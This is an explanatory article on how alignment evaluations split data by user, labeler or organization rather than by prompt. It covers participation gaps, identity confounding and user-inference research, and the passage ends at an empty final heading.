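# Splitting evaluation data by user rather than by prompt in alignment evaluations

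## What does it mean to split evaluation data by user?

Splitting evaluation data by user means testing a machine-learning model on people whose data was not used to train it. The simplest way to set aside test data is to pick individual items at random. In a split by user, the model's builder picks people instead and puts everything they wrote into the test set. The choice matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, because language models learn much of their behavior from prompts, example answers and judgements that particular people supply.

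### How people's data reaches a model

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. At this stage it continues a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one such model was given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the name, then continued with a jumble of dates and executive orders. A model with further training gave only the name and the years in office.

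Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described that further training in three steps. First, hired workers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. Next, workers compare several answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The developers use this preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the assistant answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

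The reward model turns scores into predicted choices by a simple rule. If two answers to a prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a worker prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A response that scores one point higher than another has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The rule has no term for who is judging, so everyone's choices go into one scoring function, which is then used to represent people in general. Some newer methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but those comparisons still come from particular people. Direct preference optimization is the best known of these methods, according to a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

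People therefore supply prompts at every step, demonstrations at the first and judgements at the second. According to Lambert, answers written by stronger models have largely replaced human demonstrations since 2022, but leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Developers still pay people to write prompts, and they also get data from chat products. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow this or who send feedback, along with data from employees' use of internal models.

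### Users, labelers and organizations

A person can be involved with a model in more than one way. A user writes prompts to it, usually to get something done. A labeler, either paid or a study volunteer, writes example answers or judges the model's outputs. An organization is the company or institution whose accounts send the prompts, and it may have many users. A contributor is anyone whose data goes into training, whether as a user or a labeler.

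In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, customers of OpenAI, the company that built the model, wrote most of the prompts for the later steps, while about 40 contractors judged the answers. OpenAI used the contractors' judgements both to train the model and, in the main evaluations, to test it. Labelers still do both kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes crowd workers who choose between answers, carry out safety evaluations and try to provoke bad behavior.

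In a chat application, someone who presses a thumbs-down button or picks the better of two answers is both a user and a labeler. Lambert passes on a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. Separate judges may reward flattery less, but they make long conversations hard to collect because the next turn has to wait for the judgement on the last one.

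Under current defaults, many organizations supply no training data and rely on models that learned from other people. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on an individual's chats unless that person opts out, but it does not train on data from its business products or API unless the organization opts in. Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default for its commercial products, with an exception for feedback that customers choose to send.

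Researchers can hold out users, labelers, or organizations. Holding out users tests whether the model can handle requests from new people. Holding out labelers tests whether new judges like its answers. Holding out organizations tests whether it can handle a new workplace, including the habits and wording that colleagues share. These tests can give different results on the same model. For example, an assistant might answer a new user's request in a way that meets its old labelers' standards but disappoints the user.

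### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or which version to keep, and measure the finished model on the test set after those choices. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial aimed mainly at medical research, count any data that has informed a choice as development data, whatever its label. In a split by user, each person's data therefore belongs in only one of the three sets. If developers use Ana's prompts to pick the best of ten versions, any other prompts of hers in the test set no longer come from a new user.

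Leakage occurs when training includes information that would not be available in the use the test is meant to represent. Baygin and colleagues define it relative to the intended use and reject any universal list of forbidden data. Suppose a company trains an assistant on its own employees' prompts and will offer it only to those employees. Training on their old prompts is fair, even if the test uses prompts from the same people, because the assistant will have those old prompts in real use. If the company then sells the assistant to other firms, the same split has leakage, because the assistant will not have trained on the new users' prompts. Baygin and colleagues advise first deciding what will be new when the model goes into use, then holding that out of training.

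Three rules of division matter most in alignment work:

- A prompt-level split assigns individual prompts to training or test without regard to who supplied them.
- A user-level holdout is a test set made only of items from users who have no items in training.
- An organization-level holdout applies the same rule to whole companies or institutions, with all their accounts.

The second and third are kinds of group split, the general method of keeping all items from one source on one side. The invented table below shows all three rules on twelve prompts, from four users at two companies. "Test" marks the rows that go into the test set under each rule, and the remaining rows go into training. (A validation set is left out to keep the table small.)

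| Row | Company | User | Prompt | Prompt-level split | User-level holdout | Organization-level holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northway Travel | Ana | Write a friendly reply to a guest whose flight to Lisbon is late | | | |
| 2 | Northway Travel | Ana | Write a friendly reply to a guest whose flight to Oslo is late | Test | | |
| 3 | Northway Travel | Ana | Shorten this hotel description to 50 words | | | |
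| 4 | Northway Travel | Ben | Write a friendly reply to a guest whose train to Rome is late | | | |
| 5 | Northway Travel | Ben | Turn these notes into a packing list | | | |
| 6 | Northway Travel | Ben | Draft a refund notice for a canceled tour | | | |
| 7 | Hillside Clinic | Carla | Explain this blood test to a patient in plain words | | | Test |
| 8 | Hillside Clinic | Carla | Explain this X-ray report to a patient in plain words | Test | | Test |
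| 9 | Hillside Clinic | Carla | List questions to ask before knee surgery | | | Test |
| 10 | Hillside Clinic | Dan | Summarize this visit in three lines | Test | Test | Test |
| 11 | Hillside Clinic | Dan | Explain this heart scan to a patient in plain words | | Test | Test |
| 12 | Hillside Clinic | Dan | Write a reminder about a missed appointment | | Test | Test |

The prompt-level split here holds out three rows at random, and all four users still have prompts in the training data. Row 2 differs from row 1 only in the name of a city, so a model trained on row 1 has very nearly seen row 2. Row 10 has no near-duplicate in training, but two of Dan's other prompts are there, and they provide some evidence of what Dan asks for and how.

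The user-level holdout removes Dan's rows from training, but not those of other people at Dan's workplace. Carla's rows 7 and 8 are still in training, and row 11 follows the same pattern, perhaps because the clinic gives its staff a standard phrase. Only the organization-level holdout puts every row with that phrase on the test side.

That last rule leaves only six prompts for training instead of nine, and the test now covers a single company. The test also differs from training in both its users and its topic. If the model does badly on rows 7 to 12, the cause might be unfamiliar people or the switch from travel prompts to medical ones.

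Holding out a labeler is different from holding out a user. Suppose a labeler called Lee judged the answers to each user's third prompt. Holding out Lee moves rows 3, 6, 9 and 12 to the test set but leaves all four users in training, so the test can't show how well the results apply to new users. Testing for both new labelers and new users requires new labelers to judge answers to new users' prompts.

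### What a prompt-level split cannot show

Developers have acknowledged for years that a model may behave well for the people who supplied its training data and less well for everyone else. Ouyang and colleagues, who tested only on prompts from users absent from training, wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves.

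Suppose one model answers 90 percent of new prompts acceptably when they come from people in its training data and 70 percent when they come from anyone else, while a second model manages 90 percent for everyone. A prompt-level test would report about 90 percent for both models, because all of its prompts come from people in the training data. More prompts from the same people would only make that figure more precise. A user-level holdout would give about 70 percent for the first model and 90 percent for the second. The 20-point difference in the first model's error rate between the two groups of people is its participation gap.

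Repeating the split and averaging the results does not help either, though it can make the scores look reliable. Baygin and colleagues warn that repeated splits of this sort can produce steady scores that measure the wrong thing, because the same people appear on both sides every time.

Comparing evaluation prompts with training prompts is useful, but it can't show how well a model would serve people outside the teams that supplied the training data. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports that none of its evaluation prompts appears word for word in the training data. It also measures how close each prompt is in meaning to its nearest neighbor in the training data, with higher scores meaning closer. The median was 0.45 for evaluation prompts and 0.50 for training prompts compared with one another, both far above the figure for random pairs, so the evaluation mostly contains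 new questions on topics the training data already covers. One of the teams that supplied training data had a median of 0.72 within its own prompts because it had asked the same question in several wordings. Comparing texts can reveal habits like this among contributors.

### Tests that have no users

Many safety tests contain no users to hold out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe companies' pre-release evaluations as a mix of synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts and real prompts selected for difficulty or severity. They instead replayed about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, but they could include only users who allow such use of their data, and they left out business traffic. They also removed account identifiers first, which protects privacy but prevents anyone working from the cleaned records alone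 from sorting them by user. Researchers outside the companies have less data because, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog, laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with them.

Publicly available safety datasets reflect this shortage. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 of them and finds very few with natural conversations between users and models. People wrote 70 of the datasets by hand, usually the same researchers who published them. Another 26 came from templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills in. Language models generated all the text in 21 of the 102 datasets released from 2023 on.

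For a hand-written test, splitting by user means splitting by who wrote the prompts. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) has 100 prompts across five areas of harm. One researcher drafted them all and colleagues revised them, so a random split would put the same person's writing in both parts. To learn whether a model refuses dangerous requests in general, or only requests phrased the way this group phrases them, a tester needs prompts written by other people. A different dataset may still include prompts by the same authors, since Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older ones.

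In a templated test, the natural group is the template family, meaning all the prompts that come from one pattern. HolisticBias, a test for social bias that Röttger and colleagues describe, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptive terms to make about 460,000 cases. A random split of those cases would almost certainly put every template in both training and test. The problem also arises outside safety testing. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as the software for transit information kiosks, assigned 717 cases to generating training data and held out 238 before training began. Some held-out cases still share a template with training cases. As a rough measure of this overlap, the benchmark counts how many training cases have the same origin and destination as each held-out case.

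## What does each kind of split measure?

A model can make more mistakes on test items than on its training data because the items are new, because the people who wrote them are new, or both. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, showed how to measure the two effects separately. They studied federated learning, in which many phones or computers train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Most devices may never take part in the training, but their owners still use the finished model. Similarly, a company that trains an assistant on some users' chats and offers it to everyone will serve people whose chats weren't used in training. Their definitions also work in this case, where all the data is stored in one place.

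### Three error rates and two gaps

Yuan and colleagues treat data as arriving in two steps. Chance first selects a person from a population, and that person then supplies items in their own way, such as one writer's sevens or one user's style of request. A developer wants to know how well the model would do on average across this whole process:

F(w) = E_c [ ρ_c · E_x [ f(w, x) ] ]

Here w is the model's learned settings, and f(w, x) is its loss on item x, a number that is larger for worse answers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. E means an average. The inner average covers everything person c might write, and the outer one covers everyone in the population. The weight ρ_c sets how much person c counts.

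No developer has data from everyone, so nobody can compute F exactly. The framework instead compares three error rates:

- the error on the training items themselves
- the error on new items from the people who supplied the training items
- the error on items from people absent from training, which estimates F

The out-of-sample gap is the second rate minus the first. The participation gap is the third minus the second.

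Suppose an assistant gives bad answers to 20 percent of its training prompts, 26 percent of new prompts from the same users, and 31 percent of prompts from users who are not in the training data. The out-of-sample gap is 6 percentage points (26 minus 20), and the participation gap is 5 (31 minus 26).

### The three-way split

To estimate all three rates, Yuan and colleagues divide the data twice:

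1. Set aside some of the people, say 20 percent, along with everything they wrote.
2. From each remaining person, set aside some of the items, again say 20 percent.
3. Train on what is left, then measure the error on each of the three blocks.

If 100 users wrote 50 prompts each, the first step removes 20 users and their 1,000 prompts. The second removes 10 prompts from each of the other 80 users, or 800 in all. The model trains on the remaining 3,200 prompts.

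Neither split is enough on its own. A prompt-level split of the invented assistant's data would give the 20 and 26 percent error rates but not the 31. A user-level holdout would give the 20 and the 31, so the developer would know that the error rises by 11 points but not whether new people account for 1 of those points or 10.

The three-way split measures the participation gap by testing one model on both groups. Running the two splits as separate experiments and subtracting the results is a poor substitute, because each experiment trains a different model on different data. The difference in results would therefore also reflect differences between the models.

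### What six tasks showed

Yuan and colleagues tried this on six tasks. Two use handwritten characters from the EMNIST collection, where each "client", or source of data, is one writer. In the Shakespeare task, a model predicts the next letter in a play, and each client is a speaking role. In the Stack Overflow task, it predicts the next word in posts on a programming website, and each client is a user. The other two use CIFAR, collections of small photographs with no record of who took them, so the researchers grouped similar pictures into artificial clients.

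The table gives accuracy in percent, and gaps in percentage points. All columns but the last are for federated training.

| Task | New items, training clients | Items from absent clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap | Participation gap, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| EMNIST, digits and letters | 86.3 | 85.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
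| CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 14.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 42.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Shakespeare | 56.5 | 56.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Stack Overflow | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The model did worse on absent clients in every task, and ordinary centralized training did not remove the difference. But the gaps were mostly small, never exceeding 1 point in the four tasks with natural clients. The largest came from the artificial CIFAR clients. These models recognized digits or predicted the next word, so a chat assistant's gap could be quite different. The researchers also chose their training settings using the scores on both test groups, so both count as development data under Baygin and colleagues' rule. The accuracies may therefore be slightly too high, though the choice favored neither group.

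Some people also fared much worse than the averages suggest. On digits, the model read 100 percent of test images correctly for the training writer at the 5th percentile of accuracy, and 91.7 percent for the absent writer at the 5th percentile.

The participation gap almost disappeared when the researchers used another common method of building artificial clients, which ignored who had written each digit and gave each client its own mix of labels. One client might hold mostly threes and another mostly ones. These clients differed more in their labels than the real writers did, but each client's threes came from many writers, so a new client brought no unfamiliar handwriting. The gap also nearly disappeared when the researchers used this method on the CIFAR photographs, and it returned when they grouped the photographs by appearance. Simulated users in preference research could hide a gap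 in the same way if they differ in topic but write alike.

### More prompts or more people

A developer can use the size of each gap to decide what data to collect next. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Yuan and colleagues kept the total number of training images fixed and varied how many writers supplied them, from 5 percent of the writers giving 128 images each to 80 percent giving 8 each. Spreading the images over more writers raised accuracy for writers who were not in the training data. It also raised accuracy on new images from the training writers, even though each had contributed fewer images.

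Theory points the same way. Hu, Li and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Federated Learning*, considered K people who supply m items each. They asked how much worse a trained model would do, across the whole population, than the best single model of its type. Under certain technical conditions, the shortfall is at most of the order of

1/(Km) + 1/K.

With 100 people and 10 items each, the two terms are 0.001 and 0.01. If the same people supply 1,000 items each, the first term falls to 0.00001 and the second stays at 0.01. Doubling the number of people halves both terms. The formula gives only an upper limit and leaves out constants, so these values are not predicted error rates. Without the extra conditions, Hu and colleagues obtain a weaker limit with a square root in each denominator, but more items per person still don't shrink the second term.

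Collecting training data from more people can't fix everything either. Hu and colleagues point out that even the best single model serves people badly if they differ too much. For example, if half of users want short answers and half want long ones, a single reward model will disappoint many of them.

Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, used a different method to derive a limit with the same two parts. In their limit, the part for new people depends on how much the finished model reveals about who took part in training. This part is zero if everyone's data follows the same pattern, because there is then nothing particular to learn about anyone. Privacy methods that hide who took part therefore also limit the participation gap.

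Developers can also choose contributors for variety. In *Advocating for the Silent*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that some people's data largely repeats other people's, and they propose ways to select and weight contributors accordingly. They add that most earlier research studied only how well models work for the people who took part in training.

### How a random split mixes users

A prompt-level split rarely leaves anyone out of training. Suppose each prompt has a 20 percent chance of going to the test set, independently of the others. Take a test prompt whose author wrote m prompts in all. The author is absent from training only if the other m − 1 prompts also went to the test set, so the chance that at least one of them is in training is

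1 − 0.2^(m−1).

For someone who wrote a single prompt, this is 0. For two prompts it is 80 percent, and for five it is 99.8 percent.

Real datasets easily reach these levels. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a study of personalized reward models, uses PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies. The study drops users with fewer than six conversations, which leaves 1,287 users with an average of six each. At six conversations per user, a random 80/20 split would put another conversation by the same user in the training set for 99.97 percent of test conversations. On average, only about 0.08 users would have all their conversations in the test set, so most such splits would leave no user out of training. The study avoids this by dividing users, rather than conversations, into two groups.

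If someone wrote only one prompt and it is in the test set, that person is absent from training. Such prompts therefore resemble a user-level holdout, but the people who wrote them may be unusual, such as those who tried the product once and left. One-time users can also supply few of the prompts even when they are most of the users. If 60 people write one prompt each and 40 write ten each, the one-time users are 60 percent of the people and supply 13 percent of the prompts.

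### New users and new prompts

Prompts can be familiar or new too, which gives four combinations. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used all four for a system that learns what each user prefers:

| | Prompts in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Users in training** | Training set | Validation set |
| **New users** | Calibration set | Test set |

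The system learns from the training set which qualities people tend to care about. It then estimates a new person's tastes from their choices in the calibration set. The test set measures how well it predicts that person's choices on new prompts.

A full grid requires several people to judge answers to the same prompts. If every user judges every prompt, holding out 20 percent of the users and 20 percent of the prompts leaves 64 percent of the judgements for training. Of the rest, 16 percent come from known users on new prompts, 16 percent from new users on known prompts, and 4 percent from new users on new prompts. In PRISM, no two users judged the same prompt, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play different people and add about 50 judgements per prompt.

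Biologists use a similar grid to test predictions about pairs of molecules, following a scheme by Park and Marcotte. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* sorts test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither appear in training. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* uses four classes because its pairs join two different kinds of thing, as a user and a prompt do. In both schemes, a pair can be a test item even if each half appears in training, as long as the two never appear there together. The equivalent in alignment is to hold out one labeler's opinion of an answer that other labelers have judged.

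In ordinary chat data, users write their own prompts, so a new user sends a familiar prompt only when two people happen to ask for the same thing. In the table of invented prompts above, Ben's request about a late train is nearly the same as Ana's about a late flight, so holding out all of Ben's prompts would put both familiar and new requests in the test set. To measure performance on new requests from new people, a developer would also have to remove test prompts that closely match training prompts.

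"New user" can also mean different things. *LoRe* (2025), another personalization study, reports "seen accuracy" for people in the training data and "unseen accuracy" for new people, in both cases on prompts and answers the model did not train on. But the model first learns from a few examples of each new person's choices. *One Adapts to Any* likewise sets aside half of each new user's data for this purpose, up to 50 comparisons per user in one of its datasets. These scores are for people who have already answered some questions, and may be too high for someone who has just opened the application.

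### Adding organizations

Grouping users by company adds a third level. For a workplace assistant, this would mean randomly selecting a company, then one of its employees, then one of that employee's prompts. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2026) extends the theory to any number of levels, with a separate gap for each.

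Suppose the 31 percent error rate came from testing on new users at companies already in the training data, and the rate for users at new companies is 38 percent. The rise from 20 to 38 percent then divides into 6 points for new prompts, 5 for new users at the same companies and 7 for new companies. To measure each part, a developer sets aside whole companies first, then some users at the remaining companies, and finally some prompts from the remaining users.

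A user-level holdout alone will usually miss the last 7 points, because the mixing formula applies to colleagues as well as prompts. If a company has five users and each has a 20 percent chance of going to the test set, a test user has at least one colleague in the training set 99.8 percent of the time.

Filatrella and colleagues argue that the top levels have the most influence because each draw there affects a large part of the dataset. In the example, one unusual company could shape the prompts of hundreds of employees. This result concerns theoretical limits, so measuring the size of the gap for real companies requires testing.

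### Matching the split to the use

Each intended use calls for its own test items:

| Who will use the model, and for what | Test items |
|---|---|
| Training users with standard requests | New judgements from known users on known prompts |
| Training users with new requests | New prompts from known users |
| New users with common requests | Known prompts from new users |
| New users with new requests | New prompts from new users |
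| New corporate customers | Prompts from companies absent from training |

A user is "known" here if the training data includes their prompts. If a business keeps its prompts out of training, its employees count as new users no matter how long they have used the assistant.

Many products serve both users who appear in the training data and users who don't. If the first group will send 70 percent of an assistant's requests and the second group 30 percent, the hypothetical error rates of 26 and 31 percent combine to 27.5 percent. A developer who expects the share of new users to grow can recalculate the combined rate without running another test, as long as the three-way split has produced both rates.

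The strictest split is not always the best one. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) studied models that predict associations such as which drugs act on which proteins. With random splits, a crude method that only counted how often each drug or protein appeared in positive pairs could match advanced models. Keeping every test drug and protein out of training prevents this shortcut, but the researchers call that approach "overly restrictive" because it can leave too little usable data. They instead balanced the test so that each drug and protein had about as many positive as negative pairs. Similarly, a user-level holdout would probably understate how well an assistant serves the employees whose prompts trained it.

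A holdout can also be too easy. Yuan and colleagues' framework assumes that training users and absent users come from the same population. If all the data comes from American software engineers, holding out some of them shows how the assistant will serve other American engineers. A company that plans to offer the assistant to nurses in Brazil needs test prompts from Brazilian nurses.

### Counting by user or by prompt

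Even with the right test items, the result depends on the weight ρ_c in the formula for F. Suppose a test set has 100 prompts. One user wrote 90 of them and received 9 bad answers, an error rate of 10 percent. Ten other users wrote one prompt each, and 4 of them received a bad answer. Weighting every prompt equally gives an overall error rate of 13 percent. Weighting every user equally gives 37 percent, the average of one rate of 10 percent, four of 100 percent and six of 0.

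The first figure estimates the share of requests that go wrong, which matters to a company that pays for each mistake. The second estimates the error rate for a person picked at random, which matters more if the aim is to serve everyone. Both estimates are rough because there are only eleven users.

In the results above, Yuan and colleagues weighted clients by their number of items, so people who supplied more data counted for more. They recommend reporting how scores vary across people as well as the average. Before comparing percentiles for training clients and absent clients, they gave both groups similar numbers of test items. Measuring the participation gap needs similar care, because if a developer counts by prompt for one group and by user for the other, a difference can appear even when the model serves both equally well.

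Combining the groups into one score requires another choice of weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports separate scores for users in training and new users, and an "Overall" score that is the plain average of the two. For the invented assistant, that average would be an error rate of 28.5 percent, which is right for a product that gets half its use from new users. If nearly all its users are new, the error rate will be close to 31 percent.

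## Why can a model do better on people it has already seen?

A model can score higher on familiar people because it recognizes them and has learned what to expect from them. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, call this identity confounding. They studied programs for detecting a disease that had partly learned to identify the patients instead. The same thing can happen with text, in three steps:

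1. One person's items have something in common, such as favorite words, punctuation or subjects.
2. That person's labels follow a pattern.
3. The model links the common features to the pattern, because doing so lowers its error in training.

Suppose a company pays two people to write prompts for a filter that detects harmful requests. Mia mostly writes attacks, so 90 percent of her prompts are harmful, and she starts every prompt with "Hypothetically". Noah mostly writes everyday requests, so only 10 percent of his are harmful, and he starts every prompt with "Quick question". A filter that learned only these two openings would classify 90 percent of their new prompts correctly, and this is the accuracy you would measure with a prompt-level split. Other people use both openings for all sorts of requests. If half of their prompts are harmful, the filter's accuracy on a user-level holdout would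 be only about 50 percent.

The filter can do this without a name or an account number because the text itself identifies the writer. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* describes an extreme case from brain recordings, in which a classifier trained only to tell people apart recovered their diagnoses perfectly.

### An experiment with question writers

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports the founding experiment on text, which used three datasets in which paid workers wrote full sentences. In MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to classify the relationship. In OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions, including the wrong answers, from science facts. In CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that connected two everyday concepts.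 The model was BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 that was then close to the best available on all three datasets.

The table gives accuracy in percent and changes in percentage points. The last two rows compare a test on writers absent from the training data with a random split of the same size, so a negative number means the model did worse on writers it hadn't seen.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
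|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share from the five most prolific writers | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without writer IDs | 52.2 | 53.6 | 82.9 |
| Accuracy with writer IDs | 56.4 | 55.3 | 84.5 |
| Change when one prolific writer is absent (five tests) | −13.5 to +8.2 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −3.0 to +4.6 |
| Change when five occasional writers are absent (five tests) | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

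Geva and colleagues first added the writer's ID to every example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Knowing who wrote a question therefore helps a model answer it, so training can reward a model for inferring the writer when no ID is given.

They next trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone. It had to pick out each dataset's five most prolific writers and label everyone else "other". They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a writer's items the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer, and has a maximum of 1. Scores for the five CommonsenseQA writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The score for the most prolific OpenBookQA writer, who wrote 24 percent of the dataset, was 0.8. On MNLI, all scores were below 0.5.

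The researchers then kept some writers out of training altogether. On OpenBookQA, they ran five tests with groups of occasional writers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average and 23 at worst. Each test set had only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but accuracy fell in all five. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On MNLI, for example, accuracy fell in three of the five group tests and rose in two.

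This kind of drop could occur because the writer is unfamiliar or because the writer's questions are hard. To separate these explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10, 20 or 30 percent of an absent writer's examples into training and removed an equal number of other examples. Accuracy on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five prolific writers. This suggests that unfamiliarity caused the drop, since a few more training examples should make little difference if the questions are simply hard. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, so the differences between writers there came mostly from difficulty.

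The test also explains why the model had seemed to do well on some writers missing from its training data. It scored 7.7 points higher on one unseen CommonsenseQA writer's questions than on the random split. Those questions were probably easy, which hid the drop in accuracy from not having seen the writer before. A user-level holdout with only one or two people can mislead in the same way. However, the test does not show what BERT learned from the added examples, which could have been the writer's phrasing, favorite topics or repeated questions.

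### Newer models, and people who judge instead of write

The closest later experiments on newer models involve people who rate texts written by others. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, to predict how individuals would rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The model had the same kind of output layer as reward models. The data contains about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States.

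When the same raters appeared in training and test, adding each rater's ID raised the model's scores much more than adding age, gender, race and education. When the test raters were new, neither helped. The demographic details had helped mainly with raters whose combination of details was unique, such as the only Hispanic woman of a certain age with a college degree, because the combination identified them just as an ID would. The model had mostly learned about individuals, but testing it only on known raters would have made it look as if it had learned how social groups differ in their judgements.

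Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got similar results in *You Are What You Annotate*, where they had BERT and related models learn a set of numbers for each rater. On one sentiment dataset, BERT-base correctly predicted 47 percent of known raters' labels from the text alone and 65 percent with the numbers added. For new raters, adding the numbers lowered accuracy from 44 to 38 percent. On four other datasets with many raters, accuracy for new raters fell by at most about 1.5 points. Pasting the rater's ID into the text, which had helped in the other two studies, usually made these models worse, so the benefit depends on how the model receives the information.

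On those four datasets, their models without any rater information had nearly the same accuracy for known and new raters, within 0.2 points. The comparison is imperfect because it involves separately trained models, but the pattern makes sense because these raters did not write the texts, so nothing in a text told the model who was judging it. People's judgements can follow strong personal patterns without creating much identity confounding if the model cannot tell whose judgement it is predicting.

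### Recognizing users from their prompts

In chat data, the prompt itself might reveal who wrote it. But chat users write short requests on many subjects, so they may be harder to recognize than workers who write hundreds of exam questions. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested whether users could be recognized from their prompts in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. They took 20 English opening prompts from each of 1,034 users. The median prompt was 98 characters long. Their system learned from 16 prompts per user and then had to identify who wrote other prompts from the set.

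It chose the right person 64.2 percent of the time, from about 830 candidates in each round. Guessing would succeed about 0.1 percent of the time. Counts of words and two-word phrases alone reached 63.0 percent. A network that received only a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning reached 52.4 percent, and one that received ten general measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached 24.9 percent.

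Patel and colleagues conclude that surface wording is what identifies people, because accuracy fell to 42.9 percent when another model paraphrased the test prompts. But that is still hundreds of times better than guessing, so the subjects people write about probably identify them too. Word counts reflect both a habit of writing "pls" and a daily question about the same video game.

The system was much worse at deciding whether a prompt came from any known user. Its lowest error rate was 38 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This was measured at the setting where it accepts strangers at the same rate as it rejects known users. The 64.2 percent figure therefore applies only when the author is certain to be among the candidates. A prompt-level split nearly meets that condition, because almost every test author also has prompts in the training data.

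WildChat identifies users by scrambled IP addresses, but a household or office may share one address, and a person's address may change. Patel and colleagues argue that this makes identification harder, so it would work better with verified accounts. That is plausible but not certain, because a class working on one assignment from a shared address could be easier to recognize than a single person. The study also covers only people with at least 20 suitable prompts. Its listed filters do not remove repeated prompts, so a user who pasted in the same template every day would have been easy to match.

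### Traces of people in trained language models

Patel and colleagues built a system to identify people. A language model isn't trained to do this, but it can still pick up individual habits when it learns to predict text. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) studied this as a privacy risk in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. They further trained small open models called GPT-Neo on emails, news articles or Reddit comments from some users and left other users out. The training did not use information about who wrote each text.

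The researchers could infer from the finished models whose data had gone into training, even when they used only fresh texts that were not in the training set. For emails from the company Enron, their measure ranked a random participant above a random non-participant 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This figure, called the AUC, was 66 percent for news articles, where each "user" was a website, and 56 percent for Reddit.

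The models revealed this because they had a participation gap. As training continued, they got better at predicting new texts by participants and worse at predicting texts by everyone else. The wider this gap grew, the more the models revealed. A model ten times larger predicted both groups' news articles better, but the gap hardly changed. Both models are tiny by current standards and were trained to continue text rather than score answers, so the figures may not carry over to a modern reward model.

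Several factors made participants easier to detect:

- **A large share of the training data.** The Enron set had 136 senders, and the Reddit set had 5,194 users.
- **Distinctive text.** Emails contain names and signatures. Inserting one shared phrase of about ten words into all of a Reddit user's comments raised the AUC from 56 to 65 percent.
- **Duplicates.** Removing repeated articles from the news data lowered the AUC from 65.7 to 59.1 percent.
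- **Many items per person.** In a news experiment with artificially distinctive users, the AUC was 77 percent when each supplied 100 documents and close to chance when each supplied five.

Stopping training early did little to prevent the effect. On the news data, the AUC reached 95 percent of its final value after 5 percent of training. A developer who stops when scores on new prompts from known users level off will therefore probably stop too late to prevent it.

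### When a labeler's taste passes for quality

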